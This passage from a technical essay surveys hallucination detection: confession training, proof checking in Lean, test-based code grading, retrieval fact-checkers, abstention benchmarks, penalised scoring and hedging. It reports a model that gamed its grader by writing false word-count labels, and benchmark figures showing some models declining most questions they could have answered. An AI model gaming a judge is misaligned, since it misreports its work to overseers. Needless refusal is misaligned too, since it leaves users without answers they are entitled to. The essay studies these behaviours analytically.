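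The same distinction may explain an experiment in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025). After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and reporting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that had to write a letter with a set number of words in each sentence. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whatever their true length, which fooled the judge that scored the answers. Its confessions reported the missed word counts, and their accuracy on this task eventually approached 100%.

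Yona and colleagues point out that training models to confess did not carry over to hallucinations. Barak and colleagues report that honest confession fails more often when a model is confused than when it breaks a rule on purpose, as one would expect if a confused model held no sign of its error. But the judge of the confessions needs no reference answers, so the training may never show the model which of its factual claims were false. A probe gets that information from its labels. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't volunteer their factual errors, but weaker evidence that their activations contain no sign of them.

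How much a better probe could achieve depends on how common each kind of error is. Simhi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 66% of one set of trivia questions correctly every time, but under everyday instructions it got about 5% of those wrong, or 3.4% of all the questions. It never answered another 31% correctly. Errors in spite of knowledge, the kind most likely to conflict with something else in the model, make up about a tenth of these errors, and about a twentieth on a second set of questions. A few of the other errors may also hide a correct answer, as Gekhman and colleagues found. The rest are either guesses, which a probe may detect as uncertainty, or learned falsehoods, which it can't detect, and the test doesn't show how many are of each kind.

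## Checking answers against outside evidence

A register of births can expose a false birthday that a model has learned as fact, which no probe can do. Guo and Li's memory limit doesn't apply to the register. The number of correct answers that a detector with outside evidence still flags depends on how decisive its check is. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, while a web search may find nothing or find a page that is wrong.

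### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A kernel without faults rejects every invalid proof, so it has no false negatives when used as a filter.

Lean's kernel does produce false positives, because it can't process a proof in ordinary English. It rejects correct and incorrect proofs alike until somebody translates them into Lean, a task called formalization. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb of forty hours of work per textbook page and assumes that research papers take twenty times as long per page. At that rate, a 166-page paper by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would take 132,800 hours to formalize by hand. OpenAI verified its proof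 in Lean in 17 hours. Provided the translations are right, faster formalization reduces false positives without adding false negatives, which moving a threshold can't do.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two other tools had confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds to a critic's objection that a kernel checks only how a proof is put together, not whether its argument holds. It argues that for a formal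 proof these are the same thing, whatever the intermediate definitions look like.

The kernel is also a program and can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces this to a missing check, which the Lean team fixed an hour after the report. A slightly out-of-date version of an independent checker also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated fault. By October, Lean came with four extra kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Two have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, although the software that runs them could still have faults.

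### Errors in translation

The kernel checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers whenever $n$ is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement.

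A translation error that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches its maximum. This means there is a point $x$ where the function is at least as high as at every point $y$. If a translation swaps the order of $x$ and $y$, the statement becomes only that for every $y$ there is an $x$ where the function is at least as high as at $y$, which is trivial because $x$ can be $y$ itself. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement, and a reader who trusted the theorem's name would be misled.

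*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed. Two language models then judged whether each translation kept the original meaning, and both approved only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers checked the 67 translations that Lean had accepted but the judges had not both approved, and found that 54 were wrong and 13 were faithful.

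The share of flags that were correct fell from 81% to 7% when GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, graded translations by two better models released after it. It rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted, and a review by newer models found real errors in only four of them. The reviewers and the rules for rejection differed between the two tests, but the base-rate calculation predicts a fall when the filter stays the same and the model improves. Lean also proved that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs that had received different grades.

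Software that translates a proof into Lean can also repair an error in it. *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs one step at a time. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the Lean version would not compile until the software had fixed the student's mistake, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. It causes a false negative, because a wrong argument passes the filter. The opposite mistake, error induction, turns a valid claim into a false one and causes a false positive.

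Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the argument in its paper. A valid Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but it doesn't show someone checking the paper that the written argument is right.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. When an AI agent claims to have fixed a bug, such tests can catch a wrong fix. But they cover a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass.

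*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from the web framework Django. A proper fix had to change both how Django escapes special characters and the code that processes web addresses. The developers' tests covered only the escaping, so a patch that left the address code unchanged passed them all.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how common such patches are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. For every patch that had passed, an automated auditor wrote new tests to find inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The auditor overturned 26.8% of the patches. A few of these may have been acceptable alternatives, since the audit treated the developers' fix as the standard. Formal specifications removed almost all of these false negatives. When agents wrote their own formal specifications, the audit lowered the pass rate by 0.1 points on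 average, compared with 27.0 points when they wrote specifications in structured prose.

Tests also produce false positives by rejecting correct code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) assumes that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests, but a test can require a detail that the bug report never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 82,579 patches from coding agents to score test suites both on accepting wrong patches and on rejecting correct ones.

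### Splitting, retrieving and judging

To check a factual answer, a system usually splits it into claims, retrieves text about each claim, and judges whether the text supports it. Suppose a model answers that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 1,083 feet tall. The system separates the date from the height, finds an article about the tower, and checks each claim against the article. Each step can produce both false positives and false negatives.

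Splitting a statement into parts can hide an error. The basketball report seemed to place Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team, but the claim that he scored 15 points is true on its own. Splitting can also make a filter too strict, because it accepts a statement only if every part passes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true parts at random, it will reject about 23% of true statements that have five parts ($1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$).

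Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that splitting claims into parts helped a checker their company sells catch more errors, but also led it to reject more supported statements. The checker gives each part to two or three language models and combines their replies by a fixed rule. In one set of news summaries, it caught 33 of the 57 summaries that their source articles didn't support, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading the summaries sentence by sentence, which isolated a single wrong detail. When Wikipedia statements were checked against the pages they cite, the checker accepted only 71% of the supported statements, while the single model accepted 88%. The checker often rejected a fair paraphrase, or a statement with one trivial detail missing from the source.

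Checking an answer against retrieved text causes a false positive when the text omits a true claim. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare each name, number and phrase in an answer with retrieved text, and reach an AUROC of 0.88 on answers from the model LLaMA2-13B. They define an answer as accurate if the retrieved text supports it, so a correct statement that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 counts as an error if the retrieved article leaves out the date.

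The check can miss an error (a false negative) when the retrieved page contains the same mistake as the answer, or describes another person with the same name. Shared mistakes may be common for popular misconceptions. If a model learned a falsehood from web pages, a search may well find those pages again.

Even with the right page, the judge can get details wrong. Part of Jia and colleagues' score is the number of figures that appear in both the claim and the evidence, divided by the number of different figures across the two. Suppose the article gives the tower's height as "330 metres (1,083 feet)". A claim that the tower is 1,083 feet tall matches one of the two figures and scores 0.5, the same as a false claim that it is 1,083 metres tall. Other parts of the method compare meanings and look for contradictions, so the final scores may still differ.

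In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues annotate the intermediate steps of fact-checking as well as the final verdict, because the verdict alone doesn't show which step failed.

### Checkers that have the document

Checking is easier when the system already has the source, because it doesn't have to search. The main test of this ability is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labeled datasets. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, defines the task as deciding whether a supplied text logically supports a statement.

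*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced the benchmark together with a small checker that was trained on invented errors and matched GPT-4. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for a larger version, MiniCheck-7B. Hobbs and Hinson report that the best system on the leaderboard had reached only 79.5% by November 2026, and that their own checker scored the same. Scores on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, have hardly improved. MiniCheck-7B scored 59% on it, and none of the leading systems scores above 61%. FaithBench is also still hard for detectors.

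Training a checker on one field helps mainly with material like its training data. *FISCAL* (2025) trained MiniCheck-7B further on synthetic financial claims. The model's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on test data of the same kind, but only from 59% to 63% on Fin-Fact, another financial dataset.

Balanced accuracy weights supported and unsupported claims equally, regardless of how common each is, so it doesn't show how many flags would be correct. The table gives that number for five of the datasets, calculated from Hobbs and Hinson's counts. The table treats unsupported claims as positives, as a hallucination filter would, whereas Hobbs and Hinson treat supported claims as positives.

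| Dataset | Share of claims that are unsupported | Unsupported claims caught (recall) | Supported claims flagged | Flags that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL, steps of reasoning | 77% | 85% | 4% | 99% |
| WiCE, statements from Wikipedia | 69% | 93% | 29% | 88% |
| AggreFact-CNN, news summaries | 10% | 58% | 5% | 57% |
| RAGTruth, responses based on documents | 8% | 91% | 15% | 34% |
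| ExpertQA, answers to experts' questions | 20% | 60% | 40% | 27% |

RAGTruth is probably the dataset most like a product that answers from documents. Filtering its claims with the checker would reduce the share that are unsupported from 7.8% to 0.9%, but would also remove 15% of the supported claims. Activation-based detectors did much worse on the same dataset. Only a third of the checker's flags were counted as correct, but its true precision is probably higher because the original RAGTruth annotators missed many hallucinations.

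Averaged over all eleven datasets, the checker caught 77% of unsupported claims and flagged 18% of supported ones. One of its models, used alone, caught 67% and flagged 11%. If the scores follow bell curves, both results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. So on average, the full checker seems to work mostly like that single model with a stricter threshold, though it did better than that on the news summaries.

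For some claims the separation is almost clean. In 20% of cases, the checker's two faster models both judged the claim to be supported with high confidence, and they were right about 98.7% of these. A filter that released only those claims would let few unsupported claims through but would withhold most of the supported ones.

### Checkers that have to search

A system that searches the web makes mistakes both in retrieving evidence and in judging it. The web searches that Obeso and colleagues used to label their data caught 80.6% of the errors planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

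If 25% of a model's claims were wrong, a filter with those rates would reduce the error rate to about 7% among the claims it kept, but it would discard 16% of the correct ones. On Yona and colleagues' simulated confidence scores, a filter would have to discard about 91% of the correct claims to achieve the same reduction. The comparison favors web search, because a search can easily find facts taken from Wikipedia, and planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Even so, outside evidence lets a filter remove errors while losing far fewer correct claims.

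Checking against outside evidence doesn't remove the base-rate problem. At these rates, 63% of flagged claims would be wrong if the model gets a quarter of its claims wrong, but only 21% would be if it gets 5% wrong.

Access to outside knowledge doesn't guarantee a better detector. Cherif notes that detecting factual errors typically requires such knowledge, but in Cherif's tests on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, methods that rely heavily on knowledge did worse than methods that compare repeated answers.

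### Whether this counts as detection

One objection is that these methods verify answers rather than detect errors. Checking a register of births exposes a wrong date because somebody recorded the right one, but it doesn't show that the model's own signals distinguish truth from error. Jia and colleagues themselves describe the use of retrieved evidence as a shift towards verification. Yona and colleagues' conjecture is about models without outside tools, so results obtained with a proof checker or search engine can't refute it.

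Checking answers against outside evidence arguably still counts as detection, because users care only whether the filter catches errors and keeps correct answers, and the definition of a detector doesn't limit where its score comes from. Detection is also hard to distinguish from verification in practice. Semantic entropy commonly uses a second model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and people don't usually call that verification.

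The reply is right for someone choosing a filter, but the objection still matters for claims that no available record can settle, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. For those claims, a filter can use only the model's own signals, and the scores of true and false answers overlap as before.

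## What filtering costs in deployed models, and alternatives to suppression

Most chatbots answer from memory at least some of the time, and their developers have to decide how willing each chatbot should be to guess. Training builds much of that decision into the model, so a released model behaves as if it already had a filter. Benchmarks that count abstentions separately from errors give an idea of how many correct answers this filtering removes.

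### Models that guess and models that abstain

In the 2025 results of *SimpleQA Verified*, some models answered almost all of the 1,000 short questions and others declined most of them. None of the models could search the web. The table shows percentages of all questions, except in the last column.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
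| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 36.9 |

Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but it also gave fewer right answers, in almost the same proportion, so an answer from either model was about equally likely to be correct. Claude Opus 4's abstentions may still have been selective. If it could answer fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 to begin with, abstaining more often on questions it would have got wrong could have raised its accuracy to about GPT-5's level.

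As on the original SimpleQA, GPT-5 Mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only slightly fewer right ones. If the two models have roughly the same factual knowledge, abstaining removed nearly nine errors for each correct answer lost. Abstaining lost relatively few correct answers because o4-mini was wrong on most questions, so most of the withheld answers would have been errors.

How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own version of *SimpleQA Verified*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of questions when given no additional instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added a short instruction telling models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined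 fell from 15% to under 1%. Much of the difference in how often models abstain therefore works like a threshold that a short instruction can shift. Epoch AI reports only the share of questions answered correctly, so its current figures measure what models know and no longer show how they respond when uncertain.

A harder test keeps the penalty for guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Two of the benchmark's measures are

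$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, so its rate of 81% applies to the other 61%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

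In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. The shares of wrong answers in the next table are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, and rounding could shift them by about a point.

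| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in November 2025. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered four fifths of a harder set of questions correctly and gave more than six right answers for every wrong one.

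A low hallucination rate can hide a lot of suppressed knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% was among the lowest in 2025, but more than half of the answers that the grader marked fully right or wrong were wrong. On the new version, the lowest rate is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Neither is in the top three by net score. Third place is 64, so at a 4% hallucination rate they can each have got at most about 65% of the questions right, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. If Gemini 4 Carbon got half the questions right, only about one in 26 of its answers was wrong, but that share rises to more than a quarter if it got only a tenth right.

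### Knowing more, or knowing what is missing

A developer can reduce a model's errors by making it abstain more, teaching it more facts, or improving its ability to distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't. Abstaining more reduces wrong answers but also loses some right ones, while the other two methods improve that tradeoff.

The tradeoff curve between correct and wrong answers has moved. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark's first version, which Claude 4.1 Opus had led. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Opus, and gave fewer wrong answers. Applying a threshold to the older model could not have produced this result, because a threshold can only remove answers.

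Most of that movement seems to come from knowing more. When Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time instead of declining, compared with 49% for the older model. It also left far fewer questions unanswered. Google's models show the same pattern. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 1% of these questions, and Gemini 3 Pro declined about as few on the original SimpleQA. With so few abstentions, better awareness of what the model didn't know could hardly have contributed to the gain. A filter could have made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as reliable as Gemini 3 Pro's, but with an AUROC of 0.79 and bell-curve scores, it would have discarded about a fifth of the correct answers, leaving the model right on well under half of the questions.

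These results support the view of Yona and colleagues that models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts. In their plot of the 2025 SimpleQA Verified results, no model answered nearly every question and was right nearly every time. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closer to this than any of those models, though on a different test, and it still gave wrong answers, rather than declining, to more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

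Gemini 4's 4% hallucination rate may reflect better awareness, but the rate can also fall without it. Suppose the filter from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers, is applied to two models. On a model that would get 750 of 1,000 questions right, it leaves 50 wrong answers and 350 abstentions, for a hallucination rate of 12.5%. On a model that would get 950 right, it leaves 10 wrong answers and 230 abstentions, for a rate of 4.2%. The rate falls only because the second model knows more, and 190 of its 230 abstentions hide correct answers. A fair test of awareness would make both models answer every question, then compare how well each model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

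### Choosing a threshold

The right amount of caution depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that letting an error through costs $C_E$, that suppressing a correct answer costs $C_L$, and that an answer has probability $q$ of being wrong. Releasing it has an expected cost of $q\,C_E$. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_L$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C_L}{C_E + C_L}.$$

For a trivia assistant, giving a wrong answer might be about as bad as withholding a correct one. Then $C_E = C_L = 1$, and the filter should flag answers that are more likely wrong than right. On the scores that Yona and colleagues simulated, where a quarter of the answers are wrong, this rule withholds 77 answers per 1,000, of which about 50 are errors and 27 are correct. Most errors get through, which is acceptable under this rule because nearly all the remaining answers are more likely right than wrong.

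Suppose that for an assistant that gives drug doses, an error is 99 times as bad as losing a correct answer. The filter should then flag any answer with more than a $1/(99+1)$, or 1%, chance of being wrong. On the same simulated scores, it would release about one answer in 29,000. A developer who weighs errors this heavily would conclude that such a model shouldn't give doses from memory at all.

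An outside check changes that conclusion. A check on doses that did as well as the web searches Obeso and colleagues used for labelling would keep the answers it passed within the 1% limit, provided the model was wrong less than about 4% of the time before filtering. The filter would still withhold about a sixth of the correct doses, which someone could look up by hand.

The rule needs a reliable value of $q$ for each answer, and overconfident scores will make any threshold too lax. It also needs estimates of the harm done by wrong answers and by withheld ones, which vary by user. A nurse who gets no answer might lose only a minute checking the official dosing guide, but a patient might guess, which could do more harm than the error the filter was meant to prevent.

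### Scoring that stops rewarding guesses

Developers train and select models partly by their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing. When a benchmark measures accuracy, a right answer earns one point and an error or an abstention earns nothing, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank answer always scores zero.

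The remedy is an old one from human exams, which is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty of $L$ for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects to score

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. This is the same cost rule as before, with a weight of 1 for a lost correct answer and $L$ for an error. Terven and colleagues' scoring rule is equivalent but uses a different scale.

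A single penalty for all errors is a problem because the harm varies. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, and the test measures whether it adjusts. A test with a hidden penalty can't measure this, because the model isn't given the information it needs to adjust.

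Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on the SimpleQA questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. A filter that had each model answer twice improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even at a penalty of zero, where the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining. When the models were graded on ordinary accuracy with no stated rubric, the same filter lowered every model's score, which gives developers who are optimizing for accuracy a reason to leave it out.

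A model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones is the penalty for a wrong answer above which it would score better by always abstaining. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, this ratio was about 0.8 for GPT-5, 1.2 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 2.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the new version, it is about 6.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. That model would therefore score well above zero at a penalty of 3 and below zero at a penalty of 9, unless it abstained more when the stakes were higher. Without such a change, it's good enough for a trivia assistant but still far from good enough to give drug doses from memory.

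Penalised scoring gives developers a reason to use whatever signals a model has and to look for better ones, but it can't create information that the model lacks.

### Deleting claims until an error rate is guaranteed

Withholding a long answer discards its true claims along with any false ones. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, instead deletes individual claims and guarantees a minimum probability that the remaining text has no errors.

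The method needs a set of answers whose claims people have checked. A detector gives every claim a hallucination score. For each checked answer, the developer records the lowest score among its false claims. A filter would have to delete every claim at or above this score to remove all the false claims from that answer. If an answer has no false claims, nothing needs to be deleted, so the developer records infinity.

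Suppose a developer has 99 checked answers and wants at least 90% of future answers to be free of errors. The developer sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new answer comes from the same mix of questions, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A false claim survives only if that value falls below the threshold, in one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. In general, with $n$ checked answers and a tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest value, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

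The guarantee holds however poor the detector is, because a worse detector leads to a stricter threshold, which deletes more text. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics. The amount kept on other tasks depends on the model and the detector. The next table gives rough estimates, assuming answers of twenty independent claims, normally distributed scores and a 90% guarantee.

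| Share of claims that are false | True claims deleted, AUROC 0.79 | True claims deleted, AUROC 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 39% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Long answers are harder to filter because one missed error spoils the whole response. If 10% of the claims are false, the filter has to catch about 95% of the false ones, compared with about 74% if only 2% are false. A more accurate model therefore starts with more true claims and also keeps a larger share of them, because its filter can be less strict.

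The guarantee holds only on average over all answers, so it can fail badly on one subject, such as drug interactions. It also lapses if users start asking questions unlike those in the checked set. An answer with every claim deleted counts as free of errors, so the guarantee means little unless the developer also reports how much text is left.

### Hedging instead of withholding

Yona and colleagues think models have a third option besides answering and suppressing, which is to give an answer with an indication of its confidence. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without suitable qualification. Under this definition, a wrong answer with an honest "I'm not certain" is a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

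This definition is narrower than the one used so far, and it can lower a model's hallucination rate without making any answer more accurate. It is still reasonable if the reader uses the warning. The cost rule shows why the warning might be very useful. A filter applies one threshold to everyone, but a quiz player and a nurse should act on different levels of risk. A hedge gives the probability to the person who knows the consequences, and it keeps the correct answers in a doubtful group.

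A model that hedged everything would tell the reader nothing, so the hedges have to follow the model's actual uncertainty. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty, and they measure it in two steps. The model's intrinsic confidence in an answer $A$ comes from asking the question $k$ more times and counting contradictions:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict } A}{k}.$$

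Suppose a model says Barack Obama was born in 1961. If six of ten new answers agree and four give other years, the confidence is 0.6. A new answer of "August 4, 1961" counts as agreement because it doesn't contradict "1961". This avoids the fault that made semantic entropy flag the correct date for BSkyB.

The other quantity is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. A language model acting as judge estimates it. "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness close to 1, while "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" might get 0.6. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over all the claims in a response. If confidence in the birth year is 0.6, the plain statement scores about 0.6 and the hedged one scores 1.

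A model that is nearly always confident could score well by always sounding confident. To prevent this, the main measure averages faithfulness evenly across confidence levels, from answers the model almost always contradicts to answers it always repeats. Yona and colleagues report that current models score 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 is the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

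That explanation fits only a model that always sounds certain, or one that never does. If a model has the same decisiveness $d$ on every answer, the formula gives

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for $d = 1$ but 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. A model that attached "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would therefore beat every score in the reported range, although its hedges would be useless. So the low scores do show that models sound more certain than their own repeated answers justify, but a rise to 0.75 wouldn't prove that they had learned to hedge in the right places. A measure of how well the hedges rank answers, such as AUROC, would have to accompany it.

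Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is achievable in a way that perfect accuracy isn't, since it requires only that the wording match the model's internal state, not any knowledge of the outside world. That seems right, but it also limits how much faithful uncertainty can help readers. In Guo and Li's theorem, a model with too little memory gives the same confidence to its facts and to some fabrications. Even if it hedged those claims with perfect faithfulness, the reader couldn't tell which were false.

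Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult. A training example that pairs a question with "I'm not sure" is right only for a model that lacks the fact. If the model has the fact, or learns it later, the example teaches false doubt. Models may learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. A useful hedge should also give the reason for the doubt, because "it depends on what you mean" calls for a different response from "I don't recall".

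### What readers do with a hedge

One objection to hedging is that it leaves readers to work out whether a claim is true, perhaps with no means of checking it. A filter that suppresses the answer at least spares them a claim that may be false. Yona and colleagues compare the model to a doctor, who earns patients' trust by separating a firm diagnosis from a working guess. But a doctor usually follows a working guess with a test, and many people who ask a chatbot a question won't check a hedged answer.

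Faithful hedging also leaves confident errors in place. When a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so a faithful answer states the misconception as plain fact. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such cases "honest mistakes" that they expect only better knowledge to fix. Faithful hedging might even make these errors more harmful, since readers who have learned to trust unhedged answers would have less reason to check them.

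Companies may worry most that users prefer decisive answers. People rate confident replies more highly, which is probably one reason training makes models sound so sure. Yona and colleagues reply that models need not hedge constantly. A model could mark one doubtful date in a biography, or one line of code, and leave the rest alone. They also exclude creative writing, where models are supposed to invent things.

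Experiments with users give hedging some support. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and their own answers became more accurate, though they still relied too much on its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimate how accurate language models are when they read the models' usual explanations. They overestimated less when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge which answers were right. These experiments were short, though, and people who see hedges every day may learn to skip them.

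Current benchmarks give developers little reason to have models flag uncertain answers. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified mark a hedged answer as right or wrong according to the candidate it settles on, so an error gets the same grade with or without a warning. An answer that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

### Sending doubtful answers to search or to a person

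A system can also run a search when the hallucination score is high. A false positive then triggers an unnecessary search instead of withholding a correct answer. The simulated filter had to withhold 605 of every 1,000 answers to cut errors to 5% of all questions. If the system searched for those 605 instead, and the search gave the right answer 95% of the time, users would receive about 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones, compared with 345 right and 50 wrong under suppression.

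For short factual questions, 95% may be too low. *SimpleQA Verified* recommends its benchmark only for testing memory, because models that can use tools get close to perfect scores on it. With tools, the trade-off between errors and lost answers almost disappears on questions like these.

If search works that well, a system could search every time and ignore the model's confidence. In the example, this would give 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so routing by confidence saves about 400 searches but lets through 30 more errors. Yona and colleagues still argue that tools make a model's awareness of its own uncertainty more important. Search solves what they call the storage problem, since the model no longer has to contain every fact, but it creates a control problem. The system has to decide when to search and what to believe when results conflict with each other or with the model's memory.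 They cite evidence that current search agents look up far more than they need to.

The strength of this argument depends on how slow and expensive searches are. Searching too often does little harm when a lookup takes a second and costs a fraction of a cent, but it matters much more when each step of a long task might need a slow or expensive check. The point about conflicting sources holds in both cases, because a model that cannot gauge how reliable its own knowledge is will either accept a mistaken web page or reject a correct one.

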